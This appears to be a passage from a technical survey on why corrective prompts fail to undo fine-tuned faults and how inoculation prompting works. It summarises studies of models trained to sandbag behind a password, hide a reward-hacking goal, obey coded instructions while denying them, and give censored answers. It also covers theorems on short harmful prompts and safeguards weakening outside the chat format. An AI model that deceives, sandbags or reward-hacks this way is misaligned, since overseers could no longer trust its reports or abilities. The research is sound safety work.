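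The contrast with Llama 2's mathematics training is large, but the experiments differ in several ways. Wichers and colleagues put the corrective prompt in the user's message, while Lyu and colleagues used the system prompt. Wichers and colleagues also trained a base model on two of their four datasets, and a model with only 2 billion weights on a third. The most important difference is probably the data. Llama 2 had learned to refuse harmful requests before its fine-tuning, and the mathematics solutions contained no examples of complying with them. In the four datasets, the training answers either showed the fault itself, as in the Python and Reddit data, or were consistent with a habit that leads to it, such as always agreeing with the user, so the corrective prompt had to counteract what the model had learned from them.

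### Honesty prompts on models that lie

Later experiments gave the remedy a better chance, with larger models and more elaborate prompts. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, a study from Anthropic, collected five situations in which a version of Claude makes statements that it has the knowledge to recognise as false. In two of them the model was the ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7, under pressure from the prompt. In the other three, the dishonesty came from training:

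- One model learned to solve mathematics problems at the level of a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Its training file therefore contained the kind of inferior answers that a developer with noisy data might have.
- Another learned to obey instructions written in a simple code, and to deny that it had received any.
- A third learned to exploit faults in the automated scoring used in its training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and to hide this goal when asked.

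The researchers compared several kinds of honesty prompt. The simplest was a system prompt stating that the assistant is completely honest and reveals its true intentions. Others set up an "honest-only" mode, or presented the model as an author explaining what the assistant character was thinking. The best single prompt contained 128 examples of honest answers. Prompts generally made the models more honest, but they did little to make the model with a hidden goal reveal it. That model revealed its goal in 10% of replies with prompting, compared with 36% after further fine-tuning on examples of honesty.

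Across the five situations, the models were honest 27% of the time without help, 52% after honesty fine-tuning, and 65% when an honesty prompt was added to the fine-tuning. In two of the situations, nobody had fine-tuned the model to lie. For one of those two, the researchers had selected questions that the unaided model always answered falsely, which lowers the 27% figure. The averages still show that a prompt can increase honesty further after fine-tuning. For the model with the password, the best combination of training and prompting recovered 58% of the performance it had when given the password.

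The researchers ruled out any technique that relied on knowing what the model was hiding, so these prompts could only ask for honesty in general. A developer therefore doesn't always have to be able to describe the fault, because a general request can help when the model has the right answer and withholds it. But it can't supply an answer that the model never learned, such as the current price of the internet company's basic plan.

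A researcher who trains a model to lie may create an unusually simple fault. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, instead studied models whose developers had trained them to censor political subjects. Two Qwen3 models often make false claims about topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently have the knowledge. The researchers chose 90 questions that tended to draw false answers, sampled ten replies to each, and collected more than 1,500 facts to check the replies against.

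The wording of the honesty system prompt was tuned separately for each model. The version for Qwen3-32B told it never to "lie, mislead, or withhold factual information", while the smaller model did best when told to act as a neutral encyclopedia. Three other techniques increased truthful answers more reliably. Two of them also worked through the model's input. One added to the prompt 16 truthful answers the model had previously written to unrelated questions. The other dropped the chat format and had the model continue a plain text, such as a transcript in which an "unbiased AI" was about to speak. The third was fine-tuning on general examples of honesty. No technique removed all the false answers.

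Dropping the chat format probably helped because the developers had trained the censorship into chat replies. Llama 2's safeguards were also weaker outside its chat format. Before any fine-tuning, the model gave harmful replies to 2.75% of the DirectHarm4 requests in that format and 11.75% in plain text. In both cases the trained behaviour was weaker outside the format in which the model had learned it. A corrective prompt inside the usual chat format leaves that format in place.

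### Where a corrective prompt helps

A corrective prompt helps most when the model could already do the right thing before fine-tuning and the new data does not teach the opposite. This might be true for the internet company when customers ask for something dangerous, such as how to bypass the electrical protection on a router's power supply. The original model would probably have refused, and few of the staff's replies deal with such requests. If the company leaves a safety prompt out of the training file and adds it when customers use the model, the prompt should recover much of that caution. The flattery is closer to the greatest-common-divisor dataset, so an instruction against it should help less.

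Examples may work better than instructions. Of the prompts that Wang, Treutlein and colleagues tested on their own, examples of honest answers did best, and they were also among the most reliable techniques for the censored models. The internet company could write a few replies that politely correct a customer and include them in the system prompt. Casademunt and colleagues found that using more than 16 examples did not necessarily make the answers more truthful. Examples also did not combine as well with honesty fine-tuning as other prompts did.

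Some uses of a model need only one good answer out of several. An auditor who wants to know whether a model has a hidden goal can ask the same question repeatedly and check any confession against other evidence. In the hidden-goal experiment, four replies with an honesty prompt were about as likely to include an honest one as a single reply from the best combination of fine-tuning and prompting was to be honest. A customer who receives one reply about a broken router has no other evidence to check it against.

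The developer can also use a second prompt to check answers instead of trying to improve them. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues showed the models transcripts of their own replies and asked whether the replies contained false statements. On average, a randomly chosen lie looked more suspicious to the model than a randomly chosen truthful reply 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models trained to lie did not reliably defend their lies when asked about them in a separate conversation. The internet company could use such a check to catch replies that agree with a diagnosis the model would otherwise reject, but it would miss an old price that the model had learned as correct.

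A corrective prompt needs testing on the fine-tuned model itself, because it may not have the effect its wording suggests. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with an inoculation prompt and then tried different system prompts. "You write secure code" brought out some of the broad misalignment that inoculation had suppressed, but a general prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant did not. *Conditional misalignment* reports a similar reversal with other datasets, where instructions that meant the opposite of the training prompt could still trigger the fault because they resembled that prompt in form.

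## Why a prompt cannot undo what fine-tuning taught

Corrective prompts restored most of Llama 2's caution after its mathematics training, but they did little when the training answers themselves taught the fault. There are four reasons for this, and they are not equally well established. A prompt only selects among behaviours that the weights already support, though this is an idealisation. A prompt also contains no information about which training answers were wrong, as a simple proof shows. Fine-tuning can make a model rely less on the text it receives, which is a measured effect. Finally, theorems limit what any prompt can express or prevent, but real models meet their assumptions only in part.

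### A prompt changes the odds

When a customer offers a wrong diagnosis, the internet company's fine-tuned assistant might check it, which is the good way of answering, or praise it, which is the bad way. A simple model treats the assistant as a mixture of the two:

p(y | x) = g · p_good(y | x) + (1 − g) · p_bad(y | x)

Here g is the probability that the assistant answers in the good way, and fine-tuning on flattering replies lowers it. Adding a prompt s changes the odds according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities in the light of new evidence:

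new odds = g / (1 − g) × p_good(s) / p_bad(s)

The second fraction compares how well the prompt fits each way of answering. An instruction to check the customer's explanation fits careful replies better than flattering ones, so it raises the odds of a careful reply, but it doesn't change either way of answering.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the odds of a good reply are 1 to 4, so that 80% of replies are bad. If the prompt multiplies the odds by 10, they become 10 to 4, and bad replies fall to about 29%. After heavier training on the same data, the odds might be 1 to 99. The same prompt raises them to 10 to 99, and bad replies fall only from 99% to about 91%.

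If clean training would have removed the flattery completely, R is 0.64 for the first model and 0.08 for the second, although the prompt is equally strong for both. Bringing the second model down to 29% would take a prompt that cuts the odds of flattery by a factor of nearly 250. Repeating the instruction would probably not achieve this, because a second copy adds little evidence to the first. If the program always picks the more likely way of answering, the prompt removes all the flattery from the first model and none from the second.

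Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, worked out what prompts could achieve if a model followed Bayes' rule exactly. Such a model, trained on many tasks, uses the text so far to infer which one it faces. A long enough prompt of ordinary tokens can bring it close to the best possible performance on a single task that had some probability in training. In theory, then, a prompt could elicit even a task that had only a 1% probability in training. The guarantee does not cover behaviour substantially different from everything in training, or some targets that combine several tasks.

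Researchers trained small networks to predict flips of coins with random biases. They then tried to adapt a network to a single coin with a bias of 0.2 by putting six extra inputs before each sequence. The best six ordinary flips fell short of ideal performance, but a soft prompt, which uses tuned vectors of numbers instead of tokens, reached it. Even a soft prompt could not fully adapt the network to a random choice between two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. The network had learned to treat all biases as equally likely, and with that starting point, evidence narrows its predictions toward one bias rather than two separate ones. Retraining the weights worked in this case.

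Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may depart from the ideal because their data and capacity are limited. It is also hard to tell what counts as substantially new for a model trained on much of the internet.

### An instruction supplies no missing facts

Suppose the basic plan now costs $35, but every reply in the company's log gives the old price of $30. Suppose also that a second company has an identical log but does charge $30. If the price appears nowhere else in either model's training data, identical fine-tuning gives both models the same weights. The prompt "give the correct price" then produces the same reply for both companies, so at least one of them misinforms its customers. Rewording the prompt cannot help as long as both companies use the same wording.

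The argument fails if the model has another source for the answer. If 80% of the logged replies give the right price, that majority is a source, and sampling at a low temperature already favors it. The model may also have learned the answer before fine-tuning, which is why flattery is easier to correct than a false price. The model did not know the price before fine-tuning, but it probably knew that a loose cable can interrupt a connection, and an instruction not to flatter can lead it to use that knowledge.

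Some indirect evidence comes from *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026), which gave several models the instruction "Pick the most incorrect answer" on multiple-choice tests. On OpenBookQA, a general science test, Qwen3.5-27B answered 92% to 96% of the questions correctly with ordinary prompts, but chose a wrong answer 92% of the time with the instruction. On GPQA, a graduate-level test, its accuracy with ordinary prompts was only 33% to 41%. With the instruction, it chose a wrong answer 71% of the time, which is no more than guessing among four options would produce. Following the instruction requires telling right answers from wrong ones, and the instruction had a large effect only on the test where the model could usually do that.

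The comparison has weaknesses. Another prompt raised the same model's GPQA accuracy to 54%, so the model could answer more questions correctly than ordinary prompts showed. The researchers also didn't train the model on false answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much knowledge survives such training.

### Fine-tuning can weaken the use of context

The company could put the current price list in the system prompt, but the model would still have to prefer the list to the price it learned. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek et al., 2024) measured how this preference changes during instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions. In the title, "context" means text supplied in the prompt, and "parametric" refers to knowledge stored in the model's weights.

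The researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three common datasets. Throughout training, they tested the models with prompts that contradicted what the models already knew. In one test, they supplied altered biographies of 500 real people and asked questions about them. In another, they asked the models to finish "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", where a model would normally write "fonder".

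During fine-tuning, the models relied on the context more at first and then less. When Llama2-7B was trained on TULU, a general instruction dataset, the share of its answers that followed the supplied text rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%. Scores on standard tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading kept improving, so a developer who watched only those would have missed the decline. The decline persisted even when Goyal and colleagues explicitly told the models to put the context ahead of their own knowledge.

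"Context-Parametric Inversion" traces the decline in a model's reliance on context during instruction fine-tuning to training examples whose context the model does not need. A question about which country Lionel Messi plays for might come with an overview of his career, but the model can answer it from memory. Early in training, examples that do require the context produce the largest errors and therefore have the most influence on the weights. Once the model handles those well, the other examples have more influence, and relying on memory reduces the loss further. On the Alpaca dataset, keeping only the examples that came with a context did not prevent the decline, but removing the 25% of examples that the model found easiest to answer without the context nearly prevented it.

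Goyal and colleagues proved that this rise and fall occurs in a one-layer network if the learning rate is suitable and at least as many examples need the context as don't. The proof does not cover deep networks. Remedies based on the proof had mixed results. Adding examples whose context contradicts known facts helped with the altered biographies but not with the sayings, and on Alpaca it lowered accuracy on an ordinary reading test from 76% to 62%.

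In the TULU experiment, reliance on context rose, then fell with further training, ending slightly above where it started. The datasets were ordinary, not deliberately faulty, so fine-tuning can weaken a corrective prompt whatever the quality of the answers. Fine-tuning on the internet company's log seems likely to have this effect, because most of its replies state prices and procedures without a supplied list, which trains the model to recall them.

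Later research supports the finding but shows that it depends on the data. *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also found that supervised fine-tuning can make models worse at extracting and understanding information in the user's text. Its 2024 preprint reported that few examples in three instruction datasets depended on the context. Marking those examples with a special token during training helped the models use the context when the token was present later.

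According to *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, models trained with supplied text relied more on such text and less on stored knowledge. But in *Dancing in Chains* (2024), fine-tuning Vicuna-7B on examples that depend on the context made it more faithful to the supplied text and also lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. The company's assistant could likewise get better at using a price list and worse at obeying an instruction not to praise the customer.

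### What a prompt can express

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step computes a weighted average of information from the available tokens, so each token gives a certain share of its attention to each of the others. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, proved that a prefix, meaning anything placed in front of the input, cannot change the relative sizes of these shares within the same attention step. If the prefix takes a share a, every other share shrinks by the factor 1 − a, and the output changes from t to

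t′ = a · v + (1 − a) · t

where v depends on the prefix but not on the input. For example, a word might give 60% of its attention to one word and 30% to another. If the prefix takes half, the shares become 30% and 15%, but the ratio is still 2 to 1. Fine-tuning can change the ratio.

The theorem covers prefix-tuning, which places tuned vectors in front of the input at every layer. Since prefix-tuning can do anything a text prompt can, the limit also applies to text prompts. The limit holds exactly for one attention step with fixed inputs. In a deep network, the prefix changes the first layer's output, which can alter attention in later layers, but Petrov and colleagues argue that these changes are still more restricted than those fine-tuning can make.

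One experiment illustrated the limit with a tiny network that sorted digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort into descending order with 85% accuracy, while tuning only a prefix achieved 0%. The fully fine-tuned network also scored 0% on ascending order, its original skill. By the same reasoning, neither a prefix nor a prompt should be able to bring that skill back, because the network now attends to the largest digits first.

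Prefixes worked far better when the weights still supported the skill. A network that had learned four tasks in equal proportion performed each about a quarter of the time, and a suitable prefix made it perform any one of them with at least 90% accuracy. With a prefix, a deeper network could combine two skills, sorting digits and adding one to each, with 93% accuracy, but it reached only 1% on a counting task that required a new skill. In a smaller network, adjusting some of the weights gave 92% accuracy on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of adjustable values gave 0%.

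These toy networks do not show that a prompt must fail against flattery. A chat model can already answer without flattering, so it may not need new attention patterns to stop. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) also disputes that fixed attention explains the weakness of prefix-tuning in large models. In its experiments, prefixes could change attention patterns significantly and still perform badly.

Other theorems seem to show that a prompt can make a transformer compute almost any function. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025), a review, describes a proof that a transformer with a tuned prefix can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function. Petrov and colleagues, who wrote the proof, explain that it needs a particular choice of weights. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that a soft prompt can make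 even a one-layer attention network with random weights approximate a broad class of functions.

Both results depend on tuned vectors, whereas a person writing a prompt has to choose from a fixed vocabulary. Petrov and colleagues illustrate the difference by counting. With a vocabulary of 10 tokens, a one-token prompt can select at most 10 of the 10 billion ways to assign a one-token answer to each possible one-token question.

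*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves several limits for text prompts. It assumes that the weights are fixed, that one prompt serves a whole set of questions, and that the prompt's length is at most a polynomial function of the length of the answers. Under these assumptions, for some sets of questions, no transformer can reach every possible set of answers, to a given accuracy, through changes to the prompt alone. Finding the best prompt is also NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

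A prompt's effect also depends on its length relative to the task. Prompts much shorter than the task rarely help a model that fails without a prompt, and much longer ones tend to make the model give the same answer to all questions that share a length and last token. Prompts whose length grows in proportion to the task's length can avoid both problems.

None of these theorems shows that a particular sentence will fail against a particular fault. The company needs only an adequate prompt for one task, not the best prompt for every task. A more relevant result from Yu and colleagues is that the number of examples used to develop a prompt should exceed the prompt's length if its performance on them is to carry over to new ones. If the company refines a 200-token instruction on 20 conversations, the instruction may work only on those 20.

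### Faults that keep a small probability

Just as one prompt can raise the odds of good behaviour, another can lower them. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, used a mixture like the one above to prove how little text this might take. They assume that the badly behaved part has a weight α greater than zero and stays badly behaved after every prompt. They also assume that each sentence drawn from this part provides, on average, at least an amount β of evidence that it came from there. Then some prompt brings the model's average behaviour within any chosen distance ε of the bad part's worst guaranteed level, using about

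(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences. Because of the logarithm, a much rarer fault requires only a slightly longer prompt. In an experiment on agreeableness with Llama 2 13B Chat, Wolf and colleagues estimated β at about 20. At that value, making the fault a thousand times rarer adds about a third of a sentence.

Another of their theorems covers a model that already has a corrective prompt. It assumes that this prompt is typical of the model's well-behaved part and that the well-behaved and badly behaved parts differ by no more than a set amount. With high probability, a harmful prompt still exists, and the length guaranteed to be enough grows in proportion to the length of the corrective prompt. In their experiment, the model began to behave badly after about three sentences of harmful text, and a corrective prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

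The theorems do not show how often an ordinary customer would write such text, or that real models divide into two parts of this kind. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the bad part from Llama 2, so they fine-tuned a separate copy to stand in for it. A transformer gives every possible sentence some probability, but this alone does not guarantee that the model contains a part that behaves badly after every prompt. If training removed such a part completely, the theorems would no longer apply.

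The same mathematics could help the developer. If good behaviour meets the assumptions that Wolf and colleagues made about bad behaviour, a few sentences typical of good behaviour should bring it back even after it has become rare. Those sentences would be samples of good behaviour, not instructions to behave well. This may partly explain why examples of honest answers worked better than instructions on models that lie.

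### How far a prompt can still move a model

Even prompts unrelated to the task can have large effects on capable models. In their main experiment, Batorski and colleagues had one model write system prompts about unrelated subjects and rejected any that contained words connected with the test. Over three rounds, they scored the remaining prompts on questions with known answers, kept the best five and had the model write variations on them. With the resulting prompts, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% across seven tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning. It averaged 68.0% with PromptWizard, which optimises relevant instructions for each test, and 60.1% with the best of seven general-purpose prompts.

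On GPQA, prompts of mostly meaningless characters did about as well as the readable ones. The advantage did not hold for the two smallest models, with about a billion weights each, where at least one general-purpose prompt had a slightly higher average.

If a corrective prompt fails, the good behaviour may still be in the model's weights, and a different prompt might bring it out. But it is hard to tell from a prompt's wording whether it will work, and a prompt that works on one task may fail on another. OLMo-3-7B solved 89.7% of the problems in a school mathematics test with a prompt chosen for that subject, but 14.2% with a prompt chosen for medical questions.

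Batorski and colleagues did not fine-tune their models on faulty answers, so their results do not show how much a search could recover after such training. The search also requires correct answers to score against. The internet company would have to verify several hundred replies before starting the search, and it could use those replies as training data instead.

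## Training prompts that ask for the fault

A corrective prompt is added after training has already made the fault more likely. In inoculation prompting, the developer instead adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the fault. Once the developer removes the instruction, the model usually shows much less of the fault than a model trained on the same answers without the instruction.

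Two groups published the method in October 2025. Wichers and colleagues tested it mainly on small open models and measured its effect on the skills the data was meant to teach. Tan and colleagues, who suggested the name, worked mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and studied how traits spread beyond the subject of the training data.

### The method step by step

The internet company's log is full of replies that accept whatever explanation the customer offers. To inoculate its assistant against this habit, the company would take five steps:

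1. Name the fault. Here, staff agree with the customer's diagnosis without checking it.
2. Write an instruction that requests the fault, such as "Behave as if the customer's diagnosis is correct."
3. Add the instruction to the prompt in every training example.
4. Fine-tune the model on the staff's replies without changing a word of them.
5. Leave the instruction out when customers use the assistant.

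The reply now matches the prompt, which asks for agreement. In the Python experiment, one instruction was that the code "should only work on the provided test case", which accurately describes the hard-coded answers that followed.

Wichers and colleagues put the instruction in the user's message because, in preliminary experiments, putting it in the system message reduced the desired skill more. Tan and colleagues used the system prompt and still got strong results, so the method can work in either position.

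Some of the company's replies are good, so the instruction will sometimes ask for a fault that the reply doesn't have. Wichers and colleagues tested the extreme case by adding inoculation prompts to clean training data, and found no significant loss of performance in any of their four settings. However, the model trained on clean Reddit replies got worse at following instructions in general, while the one trained on correct Python solutions did not.

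The main restriction is that someone must first notice the fault. If nobody has noticed the refunds promised to business customers, no instruction will mention them, and the model will still learn to promise them.

### Why asking for a fault can keep a model from learning it

The usual explanation is that when a prompt already predicts the fault, training has less left to teach. The two-answer calculation used earlier for the price of the basic plan shows why. Let q be the share of training replies that flatter and p the probability that the model flatters under the training prompt. The slope of the loss then pushes the log-odds of flattery, ln(p / (1 − p)), upwards in proportion to

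q − p

Suppose 90% of the training replies flatter the user. If the model flatters 10% of the time under a neutral prompt, the push toward flattery is 0.8, the difference between the two rates. If an instruction in the prompt raises the model's rate to 70% before training starts, the push is only 0.2, so training on the same replies changes the weights less.

Bhalla and colleagues call this "explaining away" a trait. They measure how much more likely an instruction s makes an answer y, using the model as it was before training:

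A(x, y) = log p(y | s, x) − log p(y | x)

In their derivation, training with the instruction subtracts a multiple of A from the signal that the model would otherwise learn from. An instruction to agree with the customer makes an opening such as "You're quite right, it must be the weather" much more likely, so A is large for that sentence. The instruction does little to make the steps for resetting a particular router more likely, so the model still has to learn those from training.

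Bhalla and colleagues derived this for training that rewards preferred answers, and tested it on the models they had deliberately taught traits such as cheerfulness. Inoculation prompting substantially reduced the traits, some more than others.

A rival explanation is conditionalisation, in which the model may learn to flatter only when the instruction is present. Any fixed sentence in the training prompts could then have a similar effect, whatever it said. Both groups tested this with instructions unrelated to the fault. In the Python experiment, four such instructions, including one forbidding code in C#, did much worse than requests for hard-coding. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that closely resembled one of their working prompts but didn't mention the fault, and it gave no protection against emergent misalignment.

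Tan and colleagues also tested whether a prompt works because of an association the model has already learned. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in German when the system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". Then they trained it further on German answers only. When this second stage used an ordinary system prompt, the model began to answer in German under the "You are Bob" prompt too. When the second stage used "You are Alice", the model continued to answer in Spanish as Bob. It had already learned to answer in German as Alice, so more German answers with that prompt gave it little to learn.

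When the researchers skipped the first stage, "You are Alice" no longer kept Bob from answering in German. This supports the explanation, but skipping that stage also meant Bob had never learned Spanish, so the two runs differ in more than the association with Alice. In a similar experiment that linked Alice to capital letters, her name worked less well than a plain instruction to write in capitals.

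Conditionalisation probably also contributes. Riché and Warncke (2026) report in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that even an arbitrary fixed training prompt can keep traits, including wanted ones, from appearing when the prompt is absent.

### A formula for the effect

Wichers and colleagues sketch a mathematical model in an appendix. It assumes that training continues until the model, given the training prompt, shows the fault at exactly the level the data rewards. The change under the training prompt is then the rewarded level minus the level that this prompt brought out before training. Only part of that change carries over when the developer removes the prompt. If k is the part that carries over, then

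change at use = k × (level the data rewards − level the prompt already elicits)

The developer adds this change to the level the untrained model shows under a neutral prompt. Suppose the levels run from 0 to 100, the data rewards flattery at a level of 90, the model starts at 10, and k is 0.9.

| Training prompt | Flattery it elicits before training | Change under the training prompt | Change at use | Flattery at use |
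|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong request for flattery | 70 | 20 | 18 | 28 |
| Weak request for flattery | 20 | 70 | 63 | 73 |
| Neutral prompt | 10 | 80 | 80 | 90 |

The last row shows ordinary training, which uses the same prompt in training and in use, so the whole change carries over and k is 1. If clean training would leave flattery at its starting level of 10, the strong request recovers 62 of the 80 points of damage, so R is about 0.78. For the weak request, R is about 0.21.

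The formula also predicts that training will reduce the fault if the prompt elicits more of it than the data contains. At an elicited level of 100, the change is −9, and flattery ends at 1. Training with a prompt that forbids the fault should increase it. If "do not praise the customer" lowered flattery to 0 before training, and k were 1, training would add 90 points and leave the model at 100, which is worse than training with no instruction. Wichers and colleagues saw examples of both effects in a small test.

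For that test, they asked GPT-4.1 mini to answer everyday requests in a style that combined two traits, then fine-tuned the same model on the answers. They used half of the 3,372 requests for training and half for evaluation, and had GPT-4.1 mini rate each trait from 0 to 100. They compared the changes with and without the inoculation prompt for eight traits under four combinations of data and prompt. In these 32 comparisons, k was consistently close to 1, and slightly lower where the changes were large.

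This case is favourable because the language model being trained had written the training answers itself, in response to nearly the same words that later served as the inoculation prompt. The prompt therefore predicted the answers unusually well. A support log written by dozens of people would be harder to predict from one sentence. Real training runs may also stop before the language model reaches the rewarded level, and k depends on how the developer measures the trait. Wichers and colleagues present the mathematical model as a source of intuition, not as a way to make accurate predictions in every case.

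### When the instruction also brings out the desired trait

The same formula applies to the trait the developer wants. If the instruction already elicits that trait, the model learns less of it from training and will lack it once the instruction is removed.

Suppose the company also wants its assistant to learn patience from the staff. The model starts at 40, the replies are at 80, and k is 1. If the instruction has no effect on patience, training closes the whole 40-point gap and the assistant ends at 80. But an instruction such as "be as warm and agreeable as you can" might raise patience to 70 before training. Training then adds only 10 points, and the finished assistant is at 50.

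When k is below 1, the assistant loses some patience even with a well-chosen instruction. If k is 0.9, an instruction that leaves patience at 40 produces an assistant with a patience of 76. To reach 80, the instruction would have to lower patience to about 36 before training, which is hard to do deliberately.

In the test with GPT-4.1 mini, how well this method worked depended on which traits were paired. In one case, the training answers were playful and brief, and the researchers wanted the model to learn only the playfulness. When the training prompts asked for brief answers, the model became almost as playful as with ordinary training and picked up almost none of the brevity. In another case, the answers were empathetic and playful, and the researchers wanted only the empathy. Asking for playful answers kept the model from learning playfulness, but also from learning empathy.

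Wichers and colleagues attribute the difference to how the model behaves when asked for each undesired trait. When asked to be brief, it isn't especially playful, but when asked to be playful, it tends to be empathetic too. So the company could have trouble separating flattery from politeness, because a model asked to flatter will probably also be polite. Asking it to accept the customer's diagnosis is safer, since a model can do that in any tone.

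### Results on the four datasets

Wichers and colleagues' main experiments use the four datasets on which corrective prompts did poorly. For each dataset, the table gives an example inoculation prompt and compares the results with those of the corrective prompt. The last column gives the correlation between how strongly an instruction elicited the fault before training and how well it worked as an inoculation. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship.

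| Training data | Example of an inoculation prompt | Compared with the corrective prompt | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems | "Your code should only work on the provided test case" (shortened) | All four inoculation prompts did better | 0.57 (on Mixtral) |
| Restaurant reviews | "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." | Even the worst of six did substantially better | 0.90 |
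| Greatest common divisors | "Behave as if the above solution is correct." | The best ones reduced agreement with wrong answers much further | 0.57 |
| Reddit replies | "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post:" | Four of five gave less toxic replies | 0.69 |

On the Python problems, inoculation raised the rate of correct solutions and lowered the rate of hacks compared with untreated training. With two of the four prompts, Qwen 2 7B solved more problems than it had before fine-tuning, even though every training answer was a hack. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the model learned from the hacks to follow instructions and write valid Python, while the inoculation prompt kept it from adopting the hard-coding. When half the training answers were correct, the model did better than the original with all four prompts. One of the best inoculations was an example of a hack,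 placed in the prompt instead of an instruction.

The researchers also tested Mixtral Instruct, which, unlike Qwen 2 7B, had already learned to follow instructions. After training with each inoculation prompt, Mixtral gave correct solutions slightly more often than the original model.

The restaurant reviews give the clearest comparison with clean data. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the ambiance shortcut, so R, calculated from accuracy, is above one half. Describing the pattern ("Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment") worked better than telling the model to produce it ("Give reviews with the ambiance category a higher sentiment"). Naming the category also helped, but spelling out the exact scores made the prompt slightly worse. The method also beat the alternatives when the shortcut involved food and the pattern was harder for the model to detect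 because the prompts no longer listed each review's topics.

The wording of the prompt mattered most on the arithmetic problems, which are the closest to the internet company's flattery. Most prompts that said the user was right, or told the model to behave as if they were, reduced its agreement with wrong answers, including on other kinds of task. Most of these prompts also slightly lowered accuracy on the greatest common divisor problems. But "Respond as if the above solution is correct" did far worse than the same sentence beginning with "Behave", a difference that a developer could not have predicted from the meaning of the two sentences.

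Training prompts that asked the model to praise the user mostly failed to reduce agreement, and some increased it. The trained model still told users that their wrong answers were right, but the researchers counted fewer compliments. Praise and agreement always appeared together in the training replies, and a person might call both flattery, but the prompts reduced only the one they asked for. To reduce both, the internet company would need to ask for both in its training prompts.

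On the Reddit data, training prompts that strongly requested a mean and disrespectful reply reduced toxicity more than milder ones. The prompt that failed asked for a response that would "trigger a moderation API", an automated filter for offensive text. A small model may be able to write a rude reply but not predict what such a filter catches. The prompts that worked also slightly raised the persuasiveness score, possibly because the scoring model gave polite arguments higher scores.

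### Choosing an instruction before training

The formula implies that a developer can choose an instruction before doing any training runs. The developer gives each candidate to the original model, measures how much of the fault the instruction brings out, and keeps the one that brings out the most. The internet company could write ten instructions, try each one on 100 messages with a wrong diagnosis, and count how often the original model agrees with the diagnosis. It should also check that the chosen instruction doesn't change the model's answers to ordinary repair questions.

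The correlations show that testing how much an instruction raises sycophancy before training is useful for filtering out candidates but unreliable for ranking them. On the arithmetic data, no instruction that failed to raise sycophancy before training worked as an inoculation, so the company could discard such candidates. But three instructions that raised sycophancy a lot also did badly. The correlations also partly reflect the difference between relevant and irrelevant instructions, because they include neutral and unrelated ones that mostly have no effect before or after training. The correlation among the serious candidates alone could be weaker.

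Some results don't fit the account at all. The example of a hack elicited no hard-coding from Mixtral before training, yet it worked well. None of the inoculation prompts elicited any hard-coding from Qwen 2 7B, yet all of them helped. In their summary of the research, Wichers and colleagues attribute this to the base model's poor instruction following. Perhaps the model learned to follow the prompts early in training, after which the prompts could begin to account for the hacks. Nobody has shown this, and choosing a prompt for a base model remains guesswork.

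### Learning one of two traits that always occur together

The four datasets each combine a skill with a fault. Tan and colleagues used a simpler pair of traits that are easy to tell apart. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the mathematics solutions mentioned earlier, which are all in Spanish and in capital letters. To see which traits had generalized, they tested the model on 100 requests from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations.

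Without inoculation, the model learned both to speak Spanish and to write in capitals. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", it almost never spoke Spanish afterwards but often wrote in capitals. When they included an instruction to use capitals instead, it spoke Spanish but almost never wrote in capitals.

After inoculation against Spanish, GPT-4.1 used capitals, the desired trait, less often, and Tan and colleagues could not explain why. In a smaller version of the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the result depended on the neutral prompt used for testing. After inoculation against Spanish, the model gave English answers in capitals 75% of the time when told to be a helpful assistant and to be concise, but only 35% when told just to be a helpful assistant. Inoculation against capitals left Spanish at 96% to 100% with the same two prompts. The choice of test prompt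 can therefore make the method look much better or worse at preserving the desired trait.

Another experiment used a mixture of solutions, half in Spanish and half in French. A model trained on this mixture without added instructions answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. The researchers then added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish examples and left the French ones without a system prompt. The model trained on this data reliably spoke French. Adding an instruction to the French half instead had the opposite result. This method required the researchers to know which examples had which trait.

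### Emergent misalignment

Tan and colleagues also tried inoculation against emergent misalignment, using three datasets that produce it: one of insecure code, one of reward hacking and one of the odd tastes in art and music described earlier. They put the same sentence in the system prompt for all three: "You are a malicious, evil assistant." They then asked each model eight open questions, 100 times each, with no system prompt, and had another model grade the answers.

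The sentence greatly reduced misaligned answers on all three datasets. This is surprising for the odd tastes, because liking out-of-tune recorder solos isn't malicious. Tan and colleagues suggest that training on such answers still makes the model more like a malicious character, and that the sentence accounts for this change in advance. The method also worked on GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-32B, where there was less misalignment to prevent.

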